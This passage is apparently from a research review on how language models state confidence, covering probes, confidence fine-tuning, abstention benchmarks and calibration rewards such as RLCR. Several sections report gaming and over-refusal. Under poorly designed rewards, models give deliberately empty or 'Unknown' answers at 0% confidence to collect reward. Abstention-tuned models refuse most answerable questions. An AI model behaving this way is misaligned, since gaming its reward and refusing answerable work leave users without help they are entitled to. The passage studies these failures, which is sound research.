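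There was no such gain on TriviaQA. Llama's Brier score was 0.170 with temperature scaling, 0.172 with re-evaluation and 0.185 with projection. The model's own probabilities apparently still ranked its answers well and were just too high.

### Probes and retraining in reasoning models

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested both a probe and retraining on models that reason at length. They trained the probe on TriviaQA questions, using the hidden state between a model's reasoning and its answer. On four sets of factual questions, the probe's ECE for Qwen3 14B was between 0.014 and 0.078, while the model's stated confidence had an ECE between 0.178 and 0.661. The probe was also better at separating correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC on Natural Questions, for example, of 0.826, compared with 0.705 for stated confidence.

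They collected the model's own responses to TriviaQA questions, replaced the confidence stated in each with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3 14B on the edited responses. On TriviaQA, the retrained model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.178 for the original reasoning model. On the other three sets, the average ECE was 0.113, compared with 0.542. Training on the unedited responses barely improved calibration.

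This fits the unreported-signal explanation, since training on one question set improved stated confidence on others. The test is imperfect because the retraining started from the base model, not the tuned one. Retraining also doesn't always work at first. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a planned attempt with Gemma 3 4B failed and that retraining worked only after a later change.

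The signal the probe found is also limited, because it mostly separates questions the model can answer correctly from questions it can't. When a model answered the same question several times and got it right only sometimes, the probe's AUROC for picking out the right answers was about 0.65. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common one.

### Faithful reports of excessive certainty

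One result seems to contradict the finding that tuning damages calibration. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) found that tuning made Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence reflect its own uncertainty more accurately. The model answered multiple-choice questions in one run and stated its confidence in another. The researchers compared the stated confidence with how widely the model had spread its probability over the options.

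In the pretrained model, stated confidence already agreed with answer uncertainty better than chance. The agreement improved after instruction tuning and after targeted tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Training on the Delegate Game also improved stated confidence, although the training examples contained only the choice to answer or delegate and no confidence figures. After training, the activations behind the confidence report held more information about answer uncertainty. Changing these activations altered the stated confidence and left accuracy mostly intact.

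*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* found similar links in a larger instruct model. Directions related to answer uncertainty carried over to stated confidence and delegation, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had a weaker effect, so the model probably has other ways to decide whether to delegate.

The ICML result concerns faithfulness, not calibration. Faithfulness is measured against the model's own uncertainty, so tuning can make the model too certain while making its reports more faithful. In the invented example below, a model answers 50 easier and 50 harder questions.

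| | Easier, before tuning | Harder, before tuning | Easier, after tuning | Harder, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Probability the model gives its answer | 80% | 50% | 98% | 90% |
| Confidence it states | 60% | 55% | 97% | 90% |

Before tuning, stated confidence differs from the model's own probability by 20 points on the easier questions and 5 on the harder ones, an average of 12.5. After tuning, the average difference is 0.5 points, so the reports are far more faithful. But the ECE of the stated confidence has risen from 0.125 to 0.285, because the model's own probabilities are now much too high and its stated confidence closely matches them.

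The easier questions get higher confidence both before and after tuning, so discrimination is unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.66 each time. Relabelling could therefore still correct the confidence figures. If tuning had instead pushed both probabilities to 98%, even a faithful report of them would no longer separate the easier questions from the harder ones.

A model can learn to express its own uncertainty faithfully while its stated confidence remains a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to express its uncertainty, which raised its average faithfulness score from 0.60 to 0.84. Its Brier score improved from 0.33 to 0.26, but the model was 41% accurate, so stating 41% confidence for every answer would have scored better, at 0.24.

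The distinction may also explain why the ICML study found that the directions for confidence and certainty align, while Miao and Ungar found almost no relation between the directions for confidence and accuracy. Stated confidence may reflect how certain the model is of its answer rather than how likely that answer is to be right.

### When repeated samples agree on a wrong answer

The best evidence that tuning destroys a signal comes from repeated sampling. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning, and it is zero when they all mean the same thing. In their work on preference optimization, Huang and colleagues report that its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.51.

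Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, had the instruct version of Qwen3 14B answer each of 790 questions about common misconceptions ten times. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers were similar enough to form a single group. Semantic entropy is zero on these questions, so its AUROC there is 0.5 by definition. The average entropy of the model's token probabilities did slightly better on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.603.

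In a subset of 200 questions, all ten answers formed a single group for 28.5% of questions with the instruct version and 1% with the base version. The size of the effect depends on the training recipe. The single-group rate was 4% in Zephyr after DPO and 0.5% in the final Tülu 3 model. Liu attributes the effect more to DPO than to supervised tuning, but the average number of groups in the Zephyr lineage fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 after supervised tuning and then to 8.01 after DPO.

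This is weaker evidence of lost information than it seems. Answers were grouped by spelling, and the base version of Qwen3 averaged more than nine groups per ten answers. Because its answers varied on nearly every question, that variation could not reveal which answers were wrong. The comparison with the base model counts groups rather than measuring AUROC, so it shows that tuning removed variety, but not that the variety had been informative. Even on questions where the instruct model's answers did vary, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.572. Answer length also affects the number of groups. On 50 questions, the share with a single group fell from 32% to 8% when the limit rose from 40 to 200 tokens.

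In *Too Consistent to Detect*, which has the same first author as BaseCal, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. They tested how well different methods separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. The table averages results across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and a set of science questions.

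| AUROC | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe, tested on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Same probe combined with one on another model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors, because these had zero entropy while some right answers varied. The probes also lost accuracy but still did much better than chance, so the hidden states held information that the samples did not reveal. Adding a probe on a second model that read the same answers improved detection further. Different models seldom share these errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

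Self-consistent errors were also about as common or slightly more common in larger models, while other errors were much rarer. As models get stronger, sampling may therefore be unable to catch a growing share of their errors.

### Which explanation fits which error

The explanation that the uncertainty signal survives fine-tuning but goes unreported fits well for errors where a model's answers vary from sample to sample. Sampling, token probabilities and probes all detect many of these errors, so the model's high stated confidence reflects poor reporting. Changing how the model is asked can make its stated confidence more accurate even without retraining, for example when a user presents the model's answer as the user's own.

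When a fine-tuned model makes confident errors on unfamiliar facts, its hidden states still carry a signal of uncertainty, but tuning has raised its output probabilities so far that they give little warning. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, ten passes of DPO barely changed how well a probe of the hidden states separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones.

Self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer across samples, come closest to a real loss of the uncertainty signal. Sampling doesn't reveal them, the model's hidden states signal them more weakly than other errors, and a second model supplies information that the first seems to lack. Training a model to report its consistency cannot help, because consistency is high for these errors too. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* reports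 that its tuned models learned to base their confidence on how much their samples vary, which would leave them exposed to these errors.

Tuning may not be the cause. Tan and colleagues did not compare these models with their base versions, and a base model trained on thousands of repetitions of the same misconception may repeat it just as consistently. In that case, there was never a signal to erase or report. Researchers could collect a tuned model's self-consistent errors, run them through its base model, and train the same kind of probe on both models. If tuning erased the signal, the probe should do clearly better on the base model than on the tuned one.

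## Supervised training to state confidence or decline to answer

If a model has an uncertainty signal that it doesn't report, training it to state its confidence should improve its stated confidence without improving its answers. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth observed this in GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*). Training models to decline questions has had more mixed results, because a model can learn to decline more often without learning which questions to decline.

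### Training on a model's agreement with itself

For each training question, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth sampled ten answers from the model and calculated what share agreed with the most common one. They then looked up how often the most common answer was right at that level of agreement, and used this accuracy as the target confidence. On a hard exam, for example, the most common answer might be right only 35% of the time when eight out of ten answers match, so the target would be 35% rather than 80%. They fine-tuned the model with ordinary log loss on sentences that gave its most common answer and the target confidence. Because these sentences contained the model's own answers, right or wrong, it had little opportunity to learn new facts.

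The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU, mostly with ten options per question), the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K, and TriviaQA. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 mini after training on all three. The last three rows cover medicine, law and common misconceptions, which it had not trained on.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30% → 33% | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
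| GSM8K | 21% → 20% | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 49% → 48% | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 |
| MetaMedQA | 69% → 68% | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| LegalBench | 58% → 62% | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |
| TruthfulQA | 81% → 78% | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |

When the researchers trained and tested on each of the first three sets separately, accuracy changed by only 0.01 on average, which could be chance. By contrast, instruction tuning and RLVR often raise accuracy while making confidence less informative. Because accuracy was stable, the gain in AUROC is unlikely to come from a change in which errors the model makes. Llama improved more on the medical exam, where its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.71 and its ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.09, while its accuracy stayed at 62%.

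The first three rows exaggerate the original overconfidence because the researchers limited the number of questions on which all ten answers agreed, which made the test set harder. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer was right on 46% of all GSM8K questions but only 23% of those in the test set. If it had stated the same confidence on the full set, its ECE would have been about 0.50 instead of 0.75. The researchers kept all the questions in MetaMedQA and TruthfulQA, and the gains there were smaller. On TruthfulQA, calibration got worse in both models. They had trained mostly on questions they got wrong, so they may have become too cautious for TruthfulQA, where they were right about 80% of the time.

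The trained confidence also removed only 30% of the uncertainty about whether GPT-4.1 mini's answers were right on TriviaQA, and even less on MetaMedQA (13%) and MMLU-Pro (7%).

A further experiment used raw agreement between samples as the target, without looking up accuracy. AUROC was about the same, but ECE was between 0.23 and 0.40. Better discrimination therefore came from the agreement, and better calibration from the marked answers. This fits evidence that trained confidence still follows output consistency, even on distant topics.

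After training, a single stated confidence was nearly as informative as the agreement between ten samples. For GPT-4.1 mini, the trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 on MMLU-Pro, 0.77 on GSM8K and 0.86 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.71, 0.80 and 0.79 for agreement between samples. Most of the computation comes before training, since sampling all three question sets required about 257,000 answers.

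### Rating one answer and comparing two

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth also trained the models on a second task, choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. The target was the question whose sampled answers agreed more. The table averages results over the medical, legal and misconception sets. "Rating" is the AUROC of stated confidence, and "comparing" is how often the model chose the question with the higher agreement.

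| Training | GPT-4.1 mini, rating | GPT-4.1 mini, comparing | Llama 3.1 70B, rating | Llama 3.1 70B, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Rating only | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Comparing only | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Training on one task did not reliably help with the other. Training on both gave the best ratings in both models and the best comparisons in GPT-4.1 mini, but Llama compared questions slightly better after training on comparisons alone. Joint training presumably used more examples, which may explain some of the gain.

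The researchers conclude that the models learned rating and comparing as separate routines. If training had sharpened one general sense of uncertainty, training on either task should have improved both. But the results are also compatible with a single internal signal that the model has to learn to report separately in each format. The comparison scores above measure agreement with the samples, not correctness. When the researchers scored GPT-4.1 mini's choices by which question it answered correctly, training on ratings alone raised its score on the medical exam from 0.66 to 0.74 but did not raise its average score.

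### Other training targets

Three other methods differ mainly in their training target. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduced confidence-supervised fine-tuning (CSFT), which uses the share of sampled answers that are correct. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses only whether a single answer is right or wrong, with no target figure for confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines the success rate on a question with the correctness of each answer.

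Suppose a model answers "Sydney" seven times and "Canberra" three times when asked for the capital of Australia.

| Method | Training target |
|---|---|
| Steyvers, Belem and Smyth | The accuracy of all answers with 70% agreement, after "Sydney" |
| Jang and colleagues | 30%, after either answer |
| Li and colleagues | No figure; one answer marked right or wrong |
| Wang and colleagues | 15% after "Sydney", 65% after "Canberra" |

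Labeling every answer with the question's success rate gives right and wrong answers the same label, so a model learns to recognize hard questions but not which of its attempts at them succeeded. The fourth method averages the success rate with the answer's own mark, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the example, the targets for the ten answers still average 30%. The method requires 50 samples per question, and the researchers use it to prepare models for reinforcement learning on confidence.

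### CSFT and the unexpected rise in accuracy

Jang and colleagues sampled ten step-by-step solutions to each of about 750 GSM8K questions and labelled each question with the share that were correct. They then trained the model only on the words that state its confidence, leaving the reasoning and answer out of the loss. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The last column gives the Brier score the tuned model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

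| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score after tuning | Brier score, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.7% → 71.3% | 0.51 → 0.81 | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| ARC-Challenge | 65.4% → 69.5% | 0.54 → 0.73 | 0.225 → 0.065 | 0.185 | 0.212 |
| MATH-500 | 41.2% → 56.6% | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.306 | 0.246 |

The gains carried over well to the science exam ARC-Challenge. On MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, the tuned model's confidence was still worse than giving every answer the same well-chosen confidence. A smaller Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) improved less. Its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68 on GSM8K but stayed at 0.60 on MATH-500.

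Accuracy rose even though the training did not target the answers, which Jang and colleagues attribute to self-checking. About 20% of the tuned Llama model's GSM8K responses included a self-check, compared with under 1.5% before tuning, and low-confidence responses were much longer. The same weights produce the reasoning and the confidence, so training on one can change the other. Self-knowledge may therefore help capability, but the self-checking explanation is tentative, and the study does not show why accuracy rose so much more on MATH-500 than elsewhere.

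In a control experiment, training on random confidence labels gave accuracy 2.1 points lower and ECE 0.05 higher than training on the correct labels. The resulting ECE of about 0.11 was still roughly half the untrained model's, so much of the improvement in calibration did not require informative labels.

The order of answer and confidence also matters. When the model was tuned to state its confidence before reasoning, it became less accurate than the original model. Penalizing drift from the original limited this loss of accuracy.

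### ConfTuner: learning from right-or-wrong marks

ConfTuner has the model answer each question once and marks the answer as right or wrong. It then reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible confidence figure, from 0% to 100%, and calculates the loss

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ · (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer's true chance of being right is η, stating confidence p has an expected cost of

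η · (1 − p)² + (1 − η) · p² = (p − η)² + η · (1 − η)

This is lowest when p equals η, so the loss is a proper scoring rule, like the ordinary Brier score. Unlike PPO-C's reward, it can teach the model intermediate confidence values such as 70%, even though each answer is marked only right or wrong.

Li and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They tested on new HotpotQA questions and on four other question sets. The table shows averages over all five.

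| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% → 57.5% | 0.592 → 0.674 | 0.277 → 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7% → 56.1% | 0.616 → 0.686 | 0.378 → 0.287 |
| Ministral 8B | 53.9% → 53.3% | 0.522 → 0.681 | 0.439 → 0.188 |

On average, confidence estimates improved in all three models and accuracy fell slightly, but some individual results were weak. On one set of reasoning questions, Ministral's ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.18 while its AUROC stayed at 0.51, so it became less overconfident but no better at spotting its errors.

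ConfTuner needs little data or training time. It used 2,000 questions with one answer each and trained for four minutes on four graphics processors. An earlier method, SaySelf, used 90,000 questions with 100 answers each and took two hours. ConfTuner still needs a person or another model to mark the answers.

Li and colleagues also froze the Llama model and trained only one added layer that read its final hidden state. This layer achieved more than three-quarters of the full method's improvement in AUROC, reaching 0.656, with an ECE of 0.131. Much of the useful information was therefore already in the model's activations before fine-tuning, as the unreported-signal explanation predicts.

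Training the Llama model to state its confidence as a percentage also improved the ratings it gave in words. When it had to choose "high", "medium" or "low", its AUROC rose from 0.572 before tuning to 0.651 after. This transfer may have worked because rating an answer in words is much closer to the trained task than comparing two questions is.

### R-Tuning and learning to say "I am unsure"

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued in *R-Tuning* that ordinary instruction tuning teaches models to guess, because it trains them to always give an answer. Their method tests the model once on every training question, then adds "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it didn't. After training on these examples, the model answers a question and then reports whether it is sure. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*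 (2025) calls the method widely adopted and uses a version in which "I don't know" replaces the answer.

Zhang and colleagues scored the models by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons across three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Most differences were under 3 points, but the largest model gained more, for example from 51.9 to 68.9 on MMLU. Average precision also depends on accuracy, so these gains do not measure discrimination alone. R-Tuning also worked on a question set outside the training data, and the researchers called refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks.

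A variant that needs no marked answers shows how training can set the threshold for declining. It samples ten answers to each question and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". The researchers chose the 50% cut-off. A different one would teach the same model to express doubt more or less often, even if its ability to rank questions by uncertainty did not change.

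### Declining more often or declining the right questions

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. Each model received five passages from a copy of the game's wiki dated March 2025. That copy contained the answers to 700 questions, and the other 300 concerned later additions to the game, such as copper horse armour. On those 300, a model had to say it lacked the information, and got no credit for claiming that the item did not exist. Among 20 models with public weights, larger ones answered more accurately but were not significantly better at declining unanswerable questions.

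The researchers also tested three models that other teams had tuned to abstain. Trust-Align's training used preference optimization and Abstain-R1's used reinforcement learning, so neither directly tests supervised methods, but the same trade-off applies to both.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a change of threshold from better discrimination. It assumes that a model's evidence that it can answer follows a bell curve for each kind of question, with the same spread, and that the model declines below some threshold. The distance between the two curves is

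d′ = z(share of unanswerable questions declined) − z(share of answerable questions declined)

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both shares but leaves d′ the same. The table adds d′ to the study's figures. The attempt rates marked "about" follow from the reported accuracies.

| | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted | d′ |
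|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 35.7% | About 98% | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 57.0% | About 96% | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 1.8 |

The Trust-Align models declined far more unanswerable questions, but they also refused more than half of the answerable ones. By this estimate, their discrimination got worse. The model that Trust-Align 3B was tuned from scored 43% on the answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, and about 57% on those that Trust-Align 3B attempted. Because of these refusals, Trust-Align 3B's accuracy over all answerable questions fell from 49% to 23%.

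Trust-Align had trained these models to answer only from the supplied documents, while this benchmark also allows answers from memory. This mismatch probably explains only a small part of the refusals, because the five supplied passages included the needed one for 91% of the answerable questions.

Abstain-R1 gives a more encouraging result. Most of its apparent improvement comes from its special prompt, which alone raised the untuned model's rate of correct refusals from 35.7% to 75.7%. With the same prompt, tuning raised that rate by 12 points and reduced attempts at answerable questions by less than 3 points. If tuning had only moved the threshold, attempts would have fallen to about 60% under the bell-curve model, so tuning probably did make the model better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

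Thakur and colleagues conclude that abstention tuning shifts the balance between declining unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, without improving the trade-off between them. Their benchmark for that trade-off is the best result from 40 configurations of other models, most of them much larger, so matching it can still be an improvement for a model with 3 billion parameters. But Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model, declined 83.3% of the unanswerable questions while attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones. This gives a d′, which measures how well the model separated the two kinds of question, of about 2.7.

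Supervised training can also teach a model to refuse selectively, at least on familiar types of question. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with "I don't know" labels, the model lost about 7 right answers per 100 questions by refusing. It would have lost about 18 if it had refused the same number of questions at random.

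## Rewards that pay for accurate confidence

Most supervised methods fix a model's confidence targets before training starts, so the targets can go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning can instead score the confidence a model states on each new attempt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence from the usual reward for a right answer.

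### The RLCR reward

The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

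If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% lowers it by 0.16 to 0.20. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance of being right would give an average of at most 0.09. Under the plain right-or-wrong reward, the 60% answer averages 0.60 whatever confidence the model states.

RLCR also changes how much more reward a right answer gets than a wrong one. The difference is 2q when the model states confidence q, whereas under the plain reward it is always 1. The incentive to be right is therefore stronger than under the plain reward when the model states more than 50% confidence, and weaker when it states less.

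### RLCR in and out of domain

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with paragraphs of source text. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed. Before stating its confidence, the RLCR model wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer. The table shows results on new HotpotQA questions and average results on six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

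| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Plain reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Plain reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained on the plain reward stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer, so its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA equals its error rate. RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate there but brought the ECE almost to zero. It also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the first one's answers. Its advantage was larger on unfamiliar questions, although its ECE of 0.21 there was still high.

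The gain in useful information was smaller than the ECE suggests. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, while a model that always gave 62% confidence would have scored 0.235.

The plain model was a weak baseline because it had never been trained to state its confidence. To see how much the written analysis contributed, Damani and colleagues gave the plain model the same analysis prompt, which lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis, using fewer than half as many tokens as with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and the analysis improved calibration further.

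RLCR's lead was less clear in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, it matched the plain reward's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. But its AUROC was 0.67, while the separate classifier reached 0.78 with the same ECE. A short round of supervised training on examples of good uncertainty analysis raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on non-mathematical questions fell to 43.8%. This version often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

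The method also worked on Olmo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, again more clearly outside the training domain. On the six other sets, their AUROC was 0.65 and 0.71 with RLCR, compared with 0.53 and 0.62 with the plain reward. On HotpotQA, both reached only 0.58.

The stated confidences also became more consistent with one another. When the Qwen2.5 model answered the same HotpotQA question repeatedly, its confidences in incompatible answers added up to roughly 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they added up to more than 100%, but the excess was smaller than with the plain reward.

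### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

A model can always get perfect calibration by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues continued training an accurate model on the squared-error penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. The reward for a correct answer has to outweigh the calibration gain from this strategy, whatever the probability p that the model's best answer is correct.

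With RLCR it does, because a deliberate error earns 0 and an honest attempt earns p², which is never less. The log score, the scoring rule behind pretraining, has no such guarantee. If it replaces the squared error, an honest model's expected reward is

p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

| Chance of being right | Squared error (RLCR) | Squared error counted twice | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
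| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the log score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth less than a deliberate error. The break-even point is about 65%. In general, the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the biggest possible value of

penalty for stating p when right − penalty for stating p when wrong

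To keep correct answers worthwhile, the bonus for a correct answer must outweigh the rate at which the expected confidence penalty rises with p, the chance of being correct. For the squared error, this rate is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is large enough. Even a bounded penalty can be too heavy. If the squared error counts twice and the bonus stays at 1, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever p is below 50%.

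Damani and colleagues produced the effect in a toy task where a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer. With the log score, the model gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. With the squared error, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, their log-score model behaved normally, with an accuracy of 59.5%.

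In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind BaseCal, then found the problem on real questions. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on a similar version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. The table shows the model's accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
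|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With squared error counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The model mostly gave up on the harder questions, as the theory predicts. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with zero confidence, which a user might prefer to a bad guess, but it also gave up on questions it could have answered. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to about zero. On an easier mathematics set, counting the squared error twice did almost no harm.

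Tan and colleagues also connected these rewards to the exams that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which subtract t/(1 − t) points for an error at a stated confidence threshold t. Averaging such exams over many thresholds always yields a reward that gives no advantage to deliberate errors. RLCR is one example. If the exam draws t at random with density 2(1 − t), and the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t, its average score is

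right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. RLCR in effect trains a model for every threshold at once, with more weight on the low ones.

### Rewards that lean toward over- or underconfidence

RLCR penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, since stating q instead of p lowers the expected reward by (q − p)². Tan and colleagues designed other rewards whose expected value is also highest at q = p, but which penalize errors in one direction more. One of them gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, misstating that chance lowers the expected reward as follows.

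| Stated confidence | Cost under RLCR | Cost under the cautious reward |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Training never reaches the ideal exactly, so models should make more of the errors that the reward penalizes less. In tests on three small models, rewards that penalized overconfidence less generally produced more overconfident models. The plain right-or-wrong reward, which doesn't penalize overconfidence at all, produced the most overconfidence. The one exception was Qwen3 4B on hard mathematics problems, where it often failed to follow the answer format, which distorted its accuracy.

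A developer of a medical model might choose the cautious reward, but training with it can still lower accuracy. On the difficult mathematics set, it reduced Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on the easiest problems from 53% to 33%, even though a model never increases its reward by deliberately answering wrong. The proofs describe the best possible policy, which training can fail to find.

### The argument that accuracy and calibration conflict

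Ma and colleagues argue that any reward combining accuracy and calibration, as RLCR's does, sets the two against each other. Their proof concerns a model's possible responses to one problem and makes two assumptions:

- The model is overconfident, so its average confidence c is higher than its accuracy.
- Its right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones, so the covariance between correctness R and confidence φ is positive.

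To become less confident on average, the model has to make high-confidence responses rarer. Those are more often right, so accuracy falls. In the proof, the inner product of the two gradients (a measure of how far they point the same way) is

−(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(R, φ)

where ℓ is the calibration loss. Overconfidence makes the derivative positive, and the second assumption makes the covariance positive, so the product is negative and the gradients conflict.

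However, the proof measures calibration against the model's accuracy without accounting for changes in that accuracy. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence in half of its responses and is right in 60% of them, and gives 85% confidence in the other half and is right in 40% of them. Its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 50%. If training reduces the first group to 40% of responses, average confidence falls to 89% but accuracy falls to 48%, so the model's overconfidence grows from 40 to 41 percentage points.

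When the loss is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, including the missing term reverses the result. The inner product becomes

2(c − accuracy) · (Var(R) − Cov(R, φ))

which is positive for an overconfident model, because confidence cannot vary with correctness by more than correctness itself varies. In this idealized setting, a step that improves accuracy also narrows the gap. RLCR's penalty applies to each response separately, and at confidences above 50% it adds to the reward for being right. Any real conflict is therefore more likely on hard problems, where an honest model states low confidence and RLCR pays little extra for a right answer.

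### DCPO: separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), does not depend on the proof. It splits each response into two parts. The tokens of the reasoning and answer get the ordinary GRPO advantage for correctness. The tokens that state the confidence get a separate advantage, based on the reward

−|q − target|

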